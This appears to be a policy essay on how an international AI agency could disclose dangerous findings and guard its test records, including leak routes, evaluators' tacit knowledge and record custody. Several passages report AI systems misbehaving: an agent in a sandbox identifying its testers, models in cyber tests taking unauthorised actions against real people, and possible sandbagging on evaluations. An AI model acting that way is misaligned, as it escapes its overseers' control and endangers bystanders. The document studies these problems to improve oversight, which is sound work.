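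*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By then the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement to calm things down (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

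The vague warning did have one good effect, which was to speed up the move to post-quantum methods at Google, Mozilla, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their completion dates up to the first half of 2027. The agencies could recommend a remedy without identifying the weakness because the new standards rest on different mathematics. This would seldom be possible in a warning about a biological danger, because naming the vaccine would also reveal the disease.

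### Should the research slow down too?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and is a founder of a company that sells encryption products. Two of the companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which supports the argument. But both had exceptionally capable models, so their experience does not show how soon a poorer laboratory would catch up.

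A pause might protect the public if it lasted until everyone had changed their encryption, but that could take years. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, as the NSA warned, and new encryption can't protect messages they have already copied. A short pause would still be useful if it gave the companies time to secure their models and findings against theft, one of the American officials' fears.

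The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the opposing view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried to control encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

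Other governments have a different reason to object to a first look. Their citizens rely on the same weak encryption, but the companies' statement mentions only the US government, and part of the NSA's job is to spy on foreigners. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after thieves had stolen the attack code. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in hospitals that had not installed the fix. An AI agency should therefore tell the people who can repair a weakness no later than it tells any intelligence service.

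### More flaws than anyone can fix

Ordinary software flaws are easier to handle, because a program's maintainers can usually repair them. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maintainers privately and set a deadline for publishing it, so that the maintainers can't ignore the report forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days. If the maintainers release a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the fix.

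AI can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Many maintainers are volunteers who have to reproduce each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else.

A fixed deadline can do damage in these conditions. Suppose a small team receives 500 valid reports at once and can fix ten flaws a week. After 90 days it will have fixed about 130, and publishing on schedule would reveal the other 370 to attackers. But scrapping the deadline would let a careless company leave its customers at risk indefinitely. The agency could instead send the most serious flaws first, with a proposed repair, and start the deadline for each batch only when the team had time to work on it. It could also publish the total numbers of reported and repaired flaws, so that outsiders could see whether the backlog was growing but attackers would not learn which programs to examine.

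### Four release rules

The agency could publish a finding immediately, wait for a fix, give recipients different amounts of detail, or announce only that a model has crossed a threshold. These options work differently for a model that coaches amateurs in biology than for one that finds a way to take over a widely used program.

**Immediate publication** is indefensible for the biological finding, because defenders would need years to develop and distribute a new vaccine, while an attacker could start studying the finding immediately. It makes more sense for the software flaw if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, because users can then disconnect the program or switch off the affected feature. Otherwise, publication gives attackers a head start over the maintainers.

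**Waiting for a fix** suits the software flaw, with a deadline that allows for the backlog, though attackers can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. For the biological finding, the company can restore the model's refusals or filter its answers, but the method remains dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets it elsewhere. A complete fix may never come, so it would be more honest to call this secrecy and have experts reconsider it every few years, for instance after a new treatment appears.

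**A bare threshold notice** treats all members alike and reveals little. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), for example, reports that in September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Such a notice is better than silence. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models without the public knowing, which leaves other governments with nothing to question. But a notice gives a hospital no way to protect itself, and other states cannot check it. If the agency announced a serious flaw without naming the program, users could not act on the warning, but if it named the program, an attacker with a capable model might need no further help.

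**Tiered release** is the only one of the four options that gets useful details to defenders while a finding is still dangerous. It is also the hardest to run, as the H5N1 dispute showed. The agency would have to base the tiers on what recipients can do with the information. It could use a secrecy classification like the OPCW's to set rules for storing the information, but not to decide who receives it.

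The best arrangement is probably a threshold notice for all member states combined with tiers for the details:

| Recipient | Biological finding | Software finding |
|---|---|---|
| Those who can fix it | The developer gets the answers and prompts; companies that sell synthetic DNA learn which orders to refuse | The maintainers get full details and a proposed repair |
| Others at risk | Other developers get an outline of the test; health ministries learn which defences to prepare | Hospitals and power companies get protective steps shortly before the fix |
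| All member states | Severity, and how confident the evaluators are | Severity and the expected date of the fix |
| The public | A threshold notice once the developer has secured the model | Full details after users have had time to install the fix |

Telling member states early gives them a chance to object to a launch, but some will pass the news on, and the agency's visible actions may reveal it anyway. The agency should have a public statement ready before it tells them, so that people don't first hear the news through rumour.

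Tiers would still leave most governments unable to examine the evidence in a dispute. The excluded states could jointly choose, say, three experts to read the full report in a guarded room and tell their governments only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This would add some risk of a leak, but far less than giving the report to 180 more governments. The agency could also publish a hash of each secret report on the day it was finished, adding a long random number to the report before hashing so that nobody could test guesses about the contents. If the experts recalculated the hash years later and it matched, they would know they were reading the original.

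## Which leaks do typologies of AI institutions leave out?

Release tiers control who reads a report, but an agency can also leak secrets without anyone passing on a document. Evaluators remember what companies tell them, and journalists notice which company the inspectors visit. People who design international AI institutions often start from a typology of possible institutions. The best-known typologies sort these by function, which makes some leaks easy to overlook.

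### Sorting institutions by what they do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that might be needed internationally. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

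"International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups the functions that international bodies could serve into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced models and share them with countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, as CERN does for particle physics.

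*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and benefit sharing. The UN's advisory body on AI also listed seven functions in an interim report in December 2023.

Both 2023 studies discuss secrecy. Ho and colleagues note that states may fear that inspections will expose their secrets to adversaries, and that security protocols would solve only part of the problem. They also warn that the Collaborative might spread dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They suggest restricting the movement of the Collaborative's model weights and perhaps excluding some states.

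Their most detailed warning concerns the Safety Project, whose researchers could copy a model's weights, clone the model from its outputs, or work out how the company trained it. They propose limiting membership, siloing information so that each team sees only its own part, and giving researchers structured access through an interface that restricts what they can do. They add that researchers can design tests without seeing a model's internals, and that those who study the internals may not need the latest model. Maas and Villalobos report an argument by Robert Trager and colleagues that national regulators would spread fewer industry secrets than international monitors.

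These precautions are sensible, but Ho and colleagues discuss each danger under a single institution. They say little about what happens when one body does several jobs and information collected for one job is useful, or dangerous, in another.

### One body, several jobs

The Governance Organization would help states implement its standards and might also monitor whether they comply. A government might ask for help because its AI regulator has only two engineers, neither of whom can check a data centre's logs. The organisation's advisers need to know this, but if its monitors found out, they would learn where the country could break the rules unnoticed. Governments that expected their requests to reach the monitors would describe their problems less frankly or not ask for help.

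Combining the Safety Project with the Collaborative would create a sharper conflict, because the same body might learn how leading companies train their models while building a rival model of its own. Ho and colleagues write that the Collaborative could easily grow into a world-leading Safety Project. Siloing would help, but they propose it only for the Safety Project, which would not be developing a competing model.

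Several of the proposals that Maas and Villalobos review would create sensitive records, including registries of important AI systems and advanced chips, and "red notice" alerts about dangerous systems, modelled on Interpol's. A chip registry would help monitors notice missing chips. But if the agency shared it with member states during an emergency, one of them could use it as a list of targets.

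If a body has n functions, information collected for one can reach another by

n(n − 1)

routes. The Governance Organization, with four functions, has 12 such routes, and a body with all eight would have 56. Most are probably harmless, but the founders would have to check each one, and a list of eight functions does not show them where to look.

National evaluators already combine functions. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it will draw on three years of testing to help develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards. That is a good use of its experience, but if it recommended to everyone an unusually good defence against model theft that it had seen at one company, it would give away that company's work. Vaguer advice would protect the company but help the others less.

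Ho and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and secrecy was not their main subject. Their typology helps decide what an agency should do, but the agency's founders also need to trace how information could get out. They should consider at least eight routes.

### What evaluators remember

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without writing it down. For example, an evaluator might learn at one company that an expensive training method had failed. If engineers at a rival later mentioned that they planned to try it, the evaluator might ask a question that sounded too sceptical, and the rival might drop the plan and save months of work.

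There seems to be no public case of an evaluator leaking one AI company's information to another, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because neither company would be likely to notice. The opportunity exists, since METR has examined internal systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and supervised reading rooms. These control access to files, but staff will still remember what they read. To keep them from taking that knowledge to a rival company, the agency could assign separate teams to competitors, as accounting firms sometimes do. If it had 30 people capable of the deepest tests and six companies to cover, each team would have five members and might lack a virologist. Nobody would know two companies' models well enough to compare them. The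 agency could let staff switch teams after a year or two, when much of what they knew would be out of date.

### Secondees and later employers

Ho and colleagues worry that a Safety Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, so they suggest dual appointments, in which researchers keep their company jobs. This would ease the shortage of experts, but a researcher could then study a rival's model while working on their own employer's. Even if the agency kept seconded researchers away from test results, as UNSCOM's experience suggests it should, those who designed the tests would still return to their companies knowing what the tests contain.

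The agency's employees will also leave, often for the industry they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. Anyone who leaves can therefore probably earn more at a company whose models they tested.

A cooling-off period would reduce the value of the information that departing evaluators take with them. The agency could keep them on its payroll for a year without access to new information. With 20 departures a year at an average salary of $250,000, this would cost $5 million annually. Forbidding them to join a developer would be cheaper, but California, where several of the leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Either rule would also put off some good candidates, because a year is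 a long time to be away from frontier research.

### Copying a model from its answers

A rival that obtained the agency's transcripts could use them for distillation, training its own model to imitate the one that was tested. Ho and colleagues foresaw this route and cite Alpaca, a 2023 project in which a Stanford team trained a small model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Alpaca imitated the OpenAI model fairly well on everyday requests but lacked many of its abilities. An evaluation with 10,000 questions would produce fewer examples, but they might come from an unreleased model with its refusals switched off and its chain of thought visible.

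American agencies say that distillation now happens on a far larger scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and collected chains of thought as well as answers. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate but call these campaigns malicious.

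According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry defended the practice more than it disputed the details, so the two governments disagree partly about what counts as theft.

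The alleged campaigns relied on access to models already on sale, not on evaluators' transcripts. An evaluation that produced 5 million tokens would supply only 0.5% of a billion tokens, so an agency's files would be a minor source for anyone who could query the same model directly. The files would matter much more if the model were unreleased. The agency could leave the transcripts on the developer's servers or delete them after grading, but it might then lack evidence it needs later.

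One of the American countermeasures could interfere with the agency's own work. The three agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An evaluator who anonymously retested a public model to check that it matched the approved version might look like a distiller. The altered answers could lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the company had switched models. The company could exempt the agency's accounts only if it knew which they were, and then the test would no longer be anonymous. Evaluators could spread their questions over many accounts and several weeks, but that would slow the test and resemble the evasion the advisory describes.

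### Test questions in the training data

Secret questions can enter a model's training data by accident. An engineer might save an evaluator's prompts while looking for a bug, and a colleague might later add them to a large collection of training text. Trask and colleagues cite research published in 2026 which found that such leaks inflate test scores, and that they do so more when the model is larger or more material has leaked. The distortion may therefore be worst for frontier models.

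A leak can make a model look safer than it is, when the model learns to refuse the particular questions in a test. But a model that has memorised the answers to questions about viruses looks more dangerous than it is, and the agency may delay a harmless product.

An agency that cannot use an enclave can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. If a model gets 80% of 300 old questions right but only 60% of 300 new ones, it has probably seen some of the old ones, because the 20-point gap is more than five times the standard error, the usual measure of random variation. With 30 questions in each set, the same gap would be less than twice the standard error and could be chance. The agency therefore needs a large reserve of new questions. At $500 of an expert's time per question, 300 would cost $150,000, and using them once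 in an ordinary test would expose them too.

### Guessing from what the agency does

If an agency visits a company only when it suspects something, everyone who sees the inspectors arrive learns of the suspicion. Investors might sell the company's shares, and thieves might conclude that it has a model worth stealing. An urgent request for virologists or a sudden delay to a launch could reveal nearly as much.

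Companies' decisions about testing already make news. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Because submission is voluntary, outsiders look for a reason when a company refuses, and they may suspect a dangerous result when the real reason is a political or contractual dispute. A legal duty to submit every frontier model would remove some of this guesswork, but the host countries would have to enact it.

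The agency could also hide its suspicions among random visits. If it makes s visits a year because of a suspicion and r at random, and the two kinds look alike from outside, the chance that any given visit reflects a suspicion is

s/(s + r)

With four suspicious cases a year, the agency would need to add 36 random visits so that only 10% of its visits were prompted by suspicion. It would have to pay for 40 visits instead of four, though the random ones might also catch violations. Running every test for the same 20 working days would stop outsiders from inferring anything from a delay, but harmless models would launch later than necessary.

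### Confidential files in commercial AI tools

An employee who asks a commercial chatbot to translate or summarise a confidential report sends its text to the chatbot's owner. In 2023, Samsung banned such tools from its devices after finding that employees had put confidential source code into ChatGPT. The problem is more awkward for an AI agency, because many of the best tools come from the companies it tests. An evaluator who asks one developer's chatbot to correct the grammar in a report on another developer's model could easily give the second developer's secrets to the first.

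A dispute over a biological discovery shows how hard it is to settle suspicions about leaks through AI tools. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had spent four years on the same system. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, Mestre said his team had often used Claude and given it important findings, and he suspected that this work had contributed to the discovery.

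Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Hunt reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

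The match proves little by itself, because two groups searching DNA databases can find the same thing independently. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data or the access logs, so they cannot rule out a leak either. If a developer's unpublished method turned up at a rival whose chatbot the agency's staff had used, the developer would have similar grounds for suspicion, and the agency would struggle to dispel it.

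The simplest remedy is to run a freely downloadable model on the agency's own computers, disconnected from the internet. The hardware might cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, which could worry some members even if no information could leave the building. The agency's tool would have to be reasonably good, because overworked staff may ignore a ban on outside tools if the permitted one is much worse.

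### One archive for many companies

An agency's archive would bring together secrets that rival companies normally keep from each other. The UK institute's results suggest what such an archive might hold. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute has tested 22 models, whose names it withheld, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and get them to perform illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and the institute identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Withholding the names would give limited protection, because someone who stole the successful prompts could try them on public models to find out which still worked.

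If six companies each had an independent 2% chance of having their test records stolen in a given year, the chance of all six sets being stolen would be less than one in ten billion. If the companies also put copies in a shared archive with the same 2% chance of a breach, that chance would rise to about 2%. It could be higher still, because the archive would attract more capable thieves than any single company's records.

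The agency could encrypt each company's records with a different key and give the keys to different employees, so that a thief who stole one key would get only one company's secrets. But evaluators learn a lot by comparing companies, and they might miss an attack that works on all six models if nobody could see all six sets of results. Evaluators could share a description of each successful attack without the transcript, but somebody would have to write and check thousands of descriptions.

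### When the model acts outside its test

Evaluators also have to protect information from the model they are testing. AI Security Institute (2026) described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself. The institute ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can identify its tester may behave differently, and one with an outside connection could pass the information on.

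Evaluators can remove names, dates and old files from the sandbox, but this takes engineers' time, and the evaluators may miss a clue that the model notices. They also need to control what the model can reach. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the tests, though no real-world harm resulted.

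The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October. The tighter controls may also make some tests less realistic, since the institute had provided internet access to give the models the same tools as a real attacker.

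## Who should hold the information: the agency, states or companies?

The founders of an AI agency would have to decide who keeps the evidence from a test. The agency could keep everything in a central archive, or it could leave the records at the developer's site, under a seal that inspectors break only if they need to. National institutes could run the tests and keep the records while the agency checks their work. Or the agency could receive only a signed yes-or-no result from the machine that ran the test. The choice affects who can cheat, what a thief could steal, and whether a country without AI companies has any reason to believe the result.

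### Proposals for an agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a five-phase route to an IAEA-like body for AI. National institutes first test new models, then share data and run some tests together. Governments then turn the resulting good practice into common standards at AI summits. Compliance monitoring starts only in the fourth phase, by comparing companies' documents with the rules and the institutes' findings, and by trying out remote cryptographic checks. Trial visits to data centres come in the fifth. National institutes would therefore probably hold most of the sensitive records for years before the agency held any.

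Belfield would also deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. This would put pressure on most countries but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, likewise proposes building on the network of national institutes, starting with a coalition of committed states instead of a universal treaty.

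Two teams at an Uppsala University workshop in April 2026 studied the same database of 99 inspection arrangements in arms control treaties and gave different advice. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It reports that international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47% of the arrangements in multilateral treaties, compared with 5% in bilateral ones. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends that governments start by overseeing their own AI companies while preparing for an international inspectorate.

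Chennery and colleagues also found that international organisations handled nine of the 13 arrangements for checking a suspected violation. Treaty writers apparently want outsiders most when one state accuses another, although the sample is small and doesn't show which inspectors did the job better. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out that the OPCW has no power to make a private AI company hand over its evaluations, so it could not simply take on the work.

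Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubts that nuclear safeguards are the right part of the IAEA to copy and prefers its advisory missions. One such mission, made up of eight international experts and one IAEA employee, went to Switzerland at the government's request to advise on protecting nuclear material (European Nuclear Society, *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*). A mission like this doesn't need an archive, but a government that wants to hide something can choose not to request one.

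Different bodies could do the verifying, reporting and auditing that Martin and Kelly describe, so the body that audits a result need not also store the evidence.

| Arrangement | What the agency keeps | What one successful theft could yield |
|---|---|---|
| Central archive | Transcripts, mark sheets and perhaps weights | Many companies' secrets and hazardous findings |
| Sealed records at the site | Conclusions and a hash of each record | One company's records |
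| National institutes | Reports on methods and results | The records of every company that one country tests |
| Signed results | A yes or no for each model | A list of verdicts, or a key for forging them |

Governments might change who holds the information as they reassess the risks of AI. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) and expect countries to accept more openness about AI if those countries think the risks are greater.

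### A central archive

With a central archive, the agency's cleared staff can read everything, and member governments see whatever the release rules allow. The archive makes some kinds of cheating easier to notice, because analysts can compare companies with one another and with their own past reports. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news and trade data. An AI agency could do the same and might notice, for example, that a company had declared 20,000 chips in a building that drew enough electricity for 50,000.

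Krawec suggests that companies send a central body confidential lists of their hardware, but rates this as hard to achieve for now because no such body exists. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be much easier to start, since it would need nobody's permission and contain no secrets.

States without AI companies would benefit from a custodian that did not work for Washington or Beijing, but they might still have little power to dispute its findings. *Who watches the watchers* examined 128 arms control agreements and found that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tend to grow together, while the power to contest findings lags behind. At the IAEA, countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the Board. An AI agency could offset a similar imbalance by letting any member request a second analysis by experts whom that member had helped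 choose.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. Routine reports of chip use, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a company trains its models. Daley therefore wants limits on how long monitors keep data, and a way for the inspected party to verify what they collected, kept and disclosed. However, deleting the data would also destroy evidence for later disputes.

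### Could the agency keep weights safe?

The agency could test models more freely if it held their weights, but it would then have to protect them. A 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it would probably stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
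|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

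In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3. Some companies have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a trillion bytes, which would give security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and ordinary insiders, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable states.

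An agency that stored the weights of American and Chinese frontier models would need SL5, the highest security level. Its most likely attackers would be governments, including some member governments whose citizens would work there. Belfield expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence services to reach the top two levels. An international agency has no intelligence service of its own. If it accepted help from the host country's service, that service would learn how the defences worked, and other members would reasonably wonder whether it had left itself a backdoor.

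Staff would be expensive too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the agency hired 200 engineers and security specialists at $500,000 each, their salaries would total $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's whole budget. Governments could afford this, since CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its members more than ten times as much. But they might be less willing to pay a security engineer more than the agency's director. The agency would also be better off without the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives out experienced people.

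Finding a building and staff that rival states both trusted would be harder than finding the money. Until the agency had them, it would be safer to test models where the weights are already stored than to copy the weights to the agency. The developer has to guard its own copy anyway, and a second, equally well-protected copy would nearly double the chance of theft.

### Sealed records at the developer's site

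The nuclear and chemical inspectorates already leave some sensitive papers at the sites they inspect. An AI agency could do the same with the full record of a test. Evaluators would put the transcripts, the scores and the exact version of the model on a computer with no network connection, encrypt the contents and seal the machine. They would take away only their conclusions and a hash of the record. If a question came up later, inspectors could return, examine the seal and check that the record still produces the same hash.

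The agency could also divide the encryption key into five shares, any three of which would open the record. The company, its government, the agency and two other member states would each hold one. With only two shares, the company and its government could not read the agency's test questions or stop the other three holders from opening the record. Those three would still need permission to enter the building, so they could not read the company's secrets without its knowledge.

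Inspectors would easily notice if someone had altered the record. If a company destroyed the machine holding it, or a government closed the site, they would look guilty, but the agency would lose the evidence of what they were hiding. Iran has shown how long a government can keep inspectors out. The agency could keep an encrypted copy in a third country, though the company might worry that someone would eventually break the encryption.

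A thief who broke into one site would get only one company's test records. But the site would also hold the company's working copies of its models, so the company would need to keep the sealed machine well away from them. Countries without AI companies could rely on the agency's conclusions as long as the host kept letting inspectors return. They would have more reason to trust those conclusions if inspectors reopened a few records at random each year, without waiting for a dispute.

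### National institutes under the agency's supervision

National institutes could keep the records under their own country's secrecy laws, send the agency a report, and explain how they tested the model. The IAEA already works partly like this, since it checks nuclear material accounts that states keep themselves.

The agency would need to check the institutes' competence and honesty. It could check competence through reviews like the IAEA's missions, which compare a country's regulator with international safety standards and recommend improvements. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) reported that the IAEA has had its own radiation safety rules reviewed in this way. The agency could also send every institute the same model, in which its engineers had hidden a dangerous ability, and see which institutes found it. The OPCW tests laboratories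 in a similar way, with samples whose contents the organisers know.

An institute could pass this test and still lie about a model that mattered to its government. The government might want the model for its armed forces, or want to spare a national champion embarrassment. The main objection to leaving the records with states is therefore that each would vouch for its own companies. Wasil and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because it relied on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons anyway, and it took defectors to expose the programme.

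Defenders of national testing can reply that governments sometimes act against their own companies. In June 2026 the US government in effect banned two of Anthropic's most capable models worldwide, after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around their safeguards, according to War on the Rocks. This case supports national testing less than it seems to, because Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the Pentagon had already been in a dispute with the company in March. Other countries could see that Washington had acted, but they could not judge whether the models were dangerous. A government might also withhold its evidence when it clears a model.

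Random retests would work better. If another country's institute repeated a quarter of the national tests, chosen at random, the agency would have a 25% chance of checking any given false report and a 68% chance of checking at least one of four. But the state would have to admit foreign evaluators at short notice, which many governments hope to avoid by testing at home.

Insiders could also expose a false report. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends rewarding and protecting whistleblowers and regularly interviewing employees in person, because a company or government might otherwise stop them from contacting inspectors.

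Defenders of company-held records can add, correctly, that a central archive would not prevent false records, because the company would still supply the model being tested. But independent evaluators who ran the test themselves would at least have seen the record being made.

National custody also protects secrets less well than it seems to. Frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, so a thief who broke into the American institute could get test records from most of the world's leading companies. Countries without AI companies would have to trust two governments that have an interest in the results. They would be better off if their own institutes ran some of the retests, which a few institutes are already able to do.

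### Signed yes-or-no results

The agency learns least if a secure enclave runs the test and sends the agency a signed result, such as "below the threshold". Belfield describes a similar way to monitor chips, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

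Even yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact score if the agency can choose a different threshold each time. A score on 300 questions can take 301 possible values, so nine answers would be enough, because they can distinguish 512 possibilities. Daley wants engineers to measure how much a monitoring system leaks through repeated questions like these. The simplest precaution is to fix the thresholds and the number of queries before the first test.

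The signature would expose a forged result or a switched model, unless someone had broken into the enclave. But the enclave would also sign misleading results from a bad test, such as one whose questions were too easy to refuse or whose automatic grader marked good answers wrong. A thief who stole the agency's files would get little more than a list of models and verdicts, but could do more harm by stealing the signing key and forging results.

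This arrangement treats countries equally in one respect, since any government with a competent cryptographer can check the signature, though none could check the reasoning behind the result. A country without AI companies would also have to trust foreign chips and a test that other countries had probably written.

### State A doubts state B's report

Suppose states A and B have agreed to require special safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 30% of 300 difficult virology questions. B reports that its newest model got 66 right, or 22%. A is suspicious because an older and smaller model from the same company scored 27%. The company plans to launch the new model in three weeks.

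Bad luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the result. The standard error on a score of 22% is about 2.4 percentage points, so the score is more than three standard errors below the threshold. If A is right, the evaluators probably asked the questions badly, the model held back, or somebody in B cheated. Asking another 300 questions in the same way would not show which of these happened.

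With a **central archive**, the agency could start work the same day. Graders from other countries would mark the answers again to catch a dishonest mark sheet, and would look for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance. If the agency had the weights, it could fine-tune the model and repeat the test without asking B for anything. This would give A its best answer, but B would have had to send its most valuable model abroad long before anyone doubted the report.

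If the records were under seal at the company's site, inspectors could do much the same work there after a few days' travel. B could object to some of the inspectors or delay their visas, and with three weeks to go, the launch might happen before they finished. The OPCW can start a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI treaty could set a similar deadline and forbid the launch until the inspectors had finished.

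If **B's institute** had the records, the agency would first ask how it had run the test. It might learn that the institute had spent only four days testing and had never received a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. That would explain the low score without proving bad faith. The agency could then ask a third country's institute to repeat the test in B. If B refused, A would have only B's word and a critique of the institute's methods.

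A **signed result** would let the agency quickly confirm that B had run the agreed program on the agreed model. This would rule out falsified scores if A trusted the enclave, but B would own the machine it ran on. The result would not show whether the model had performed below its ability. A could propose a second program with better prompts, but B would have to approve it, and nobody could read the disputed answers.

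For this dispute, sealed records and a retest by a third country's evaluators would serve A almost as well as a central archive. B would have to admit the evaluators for a week, but its model would never leave the country.

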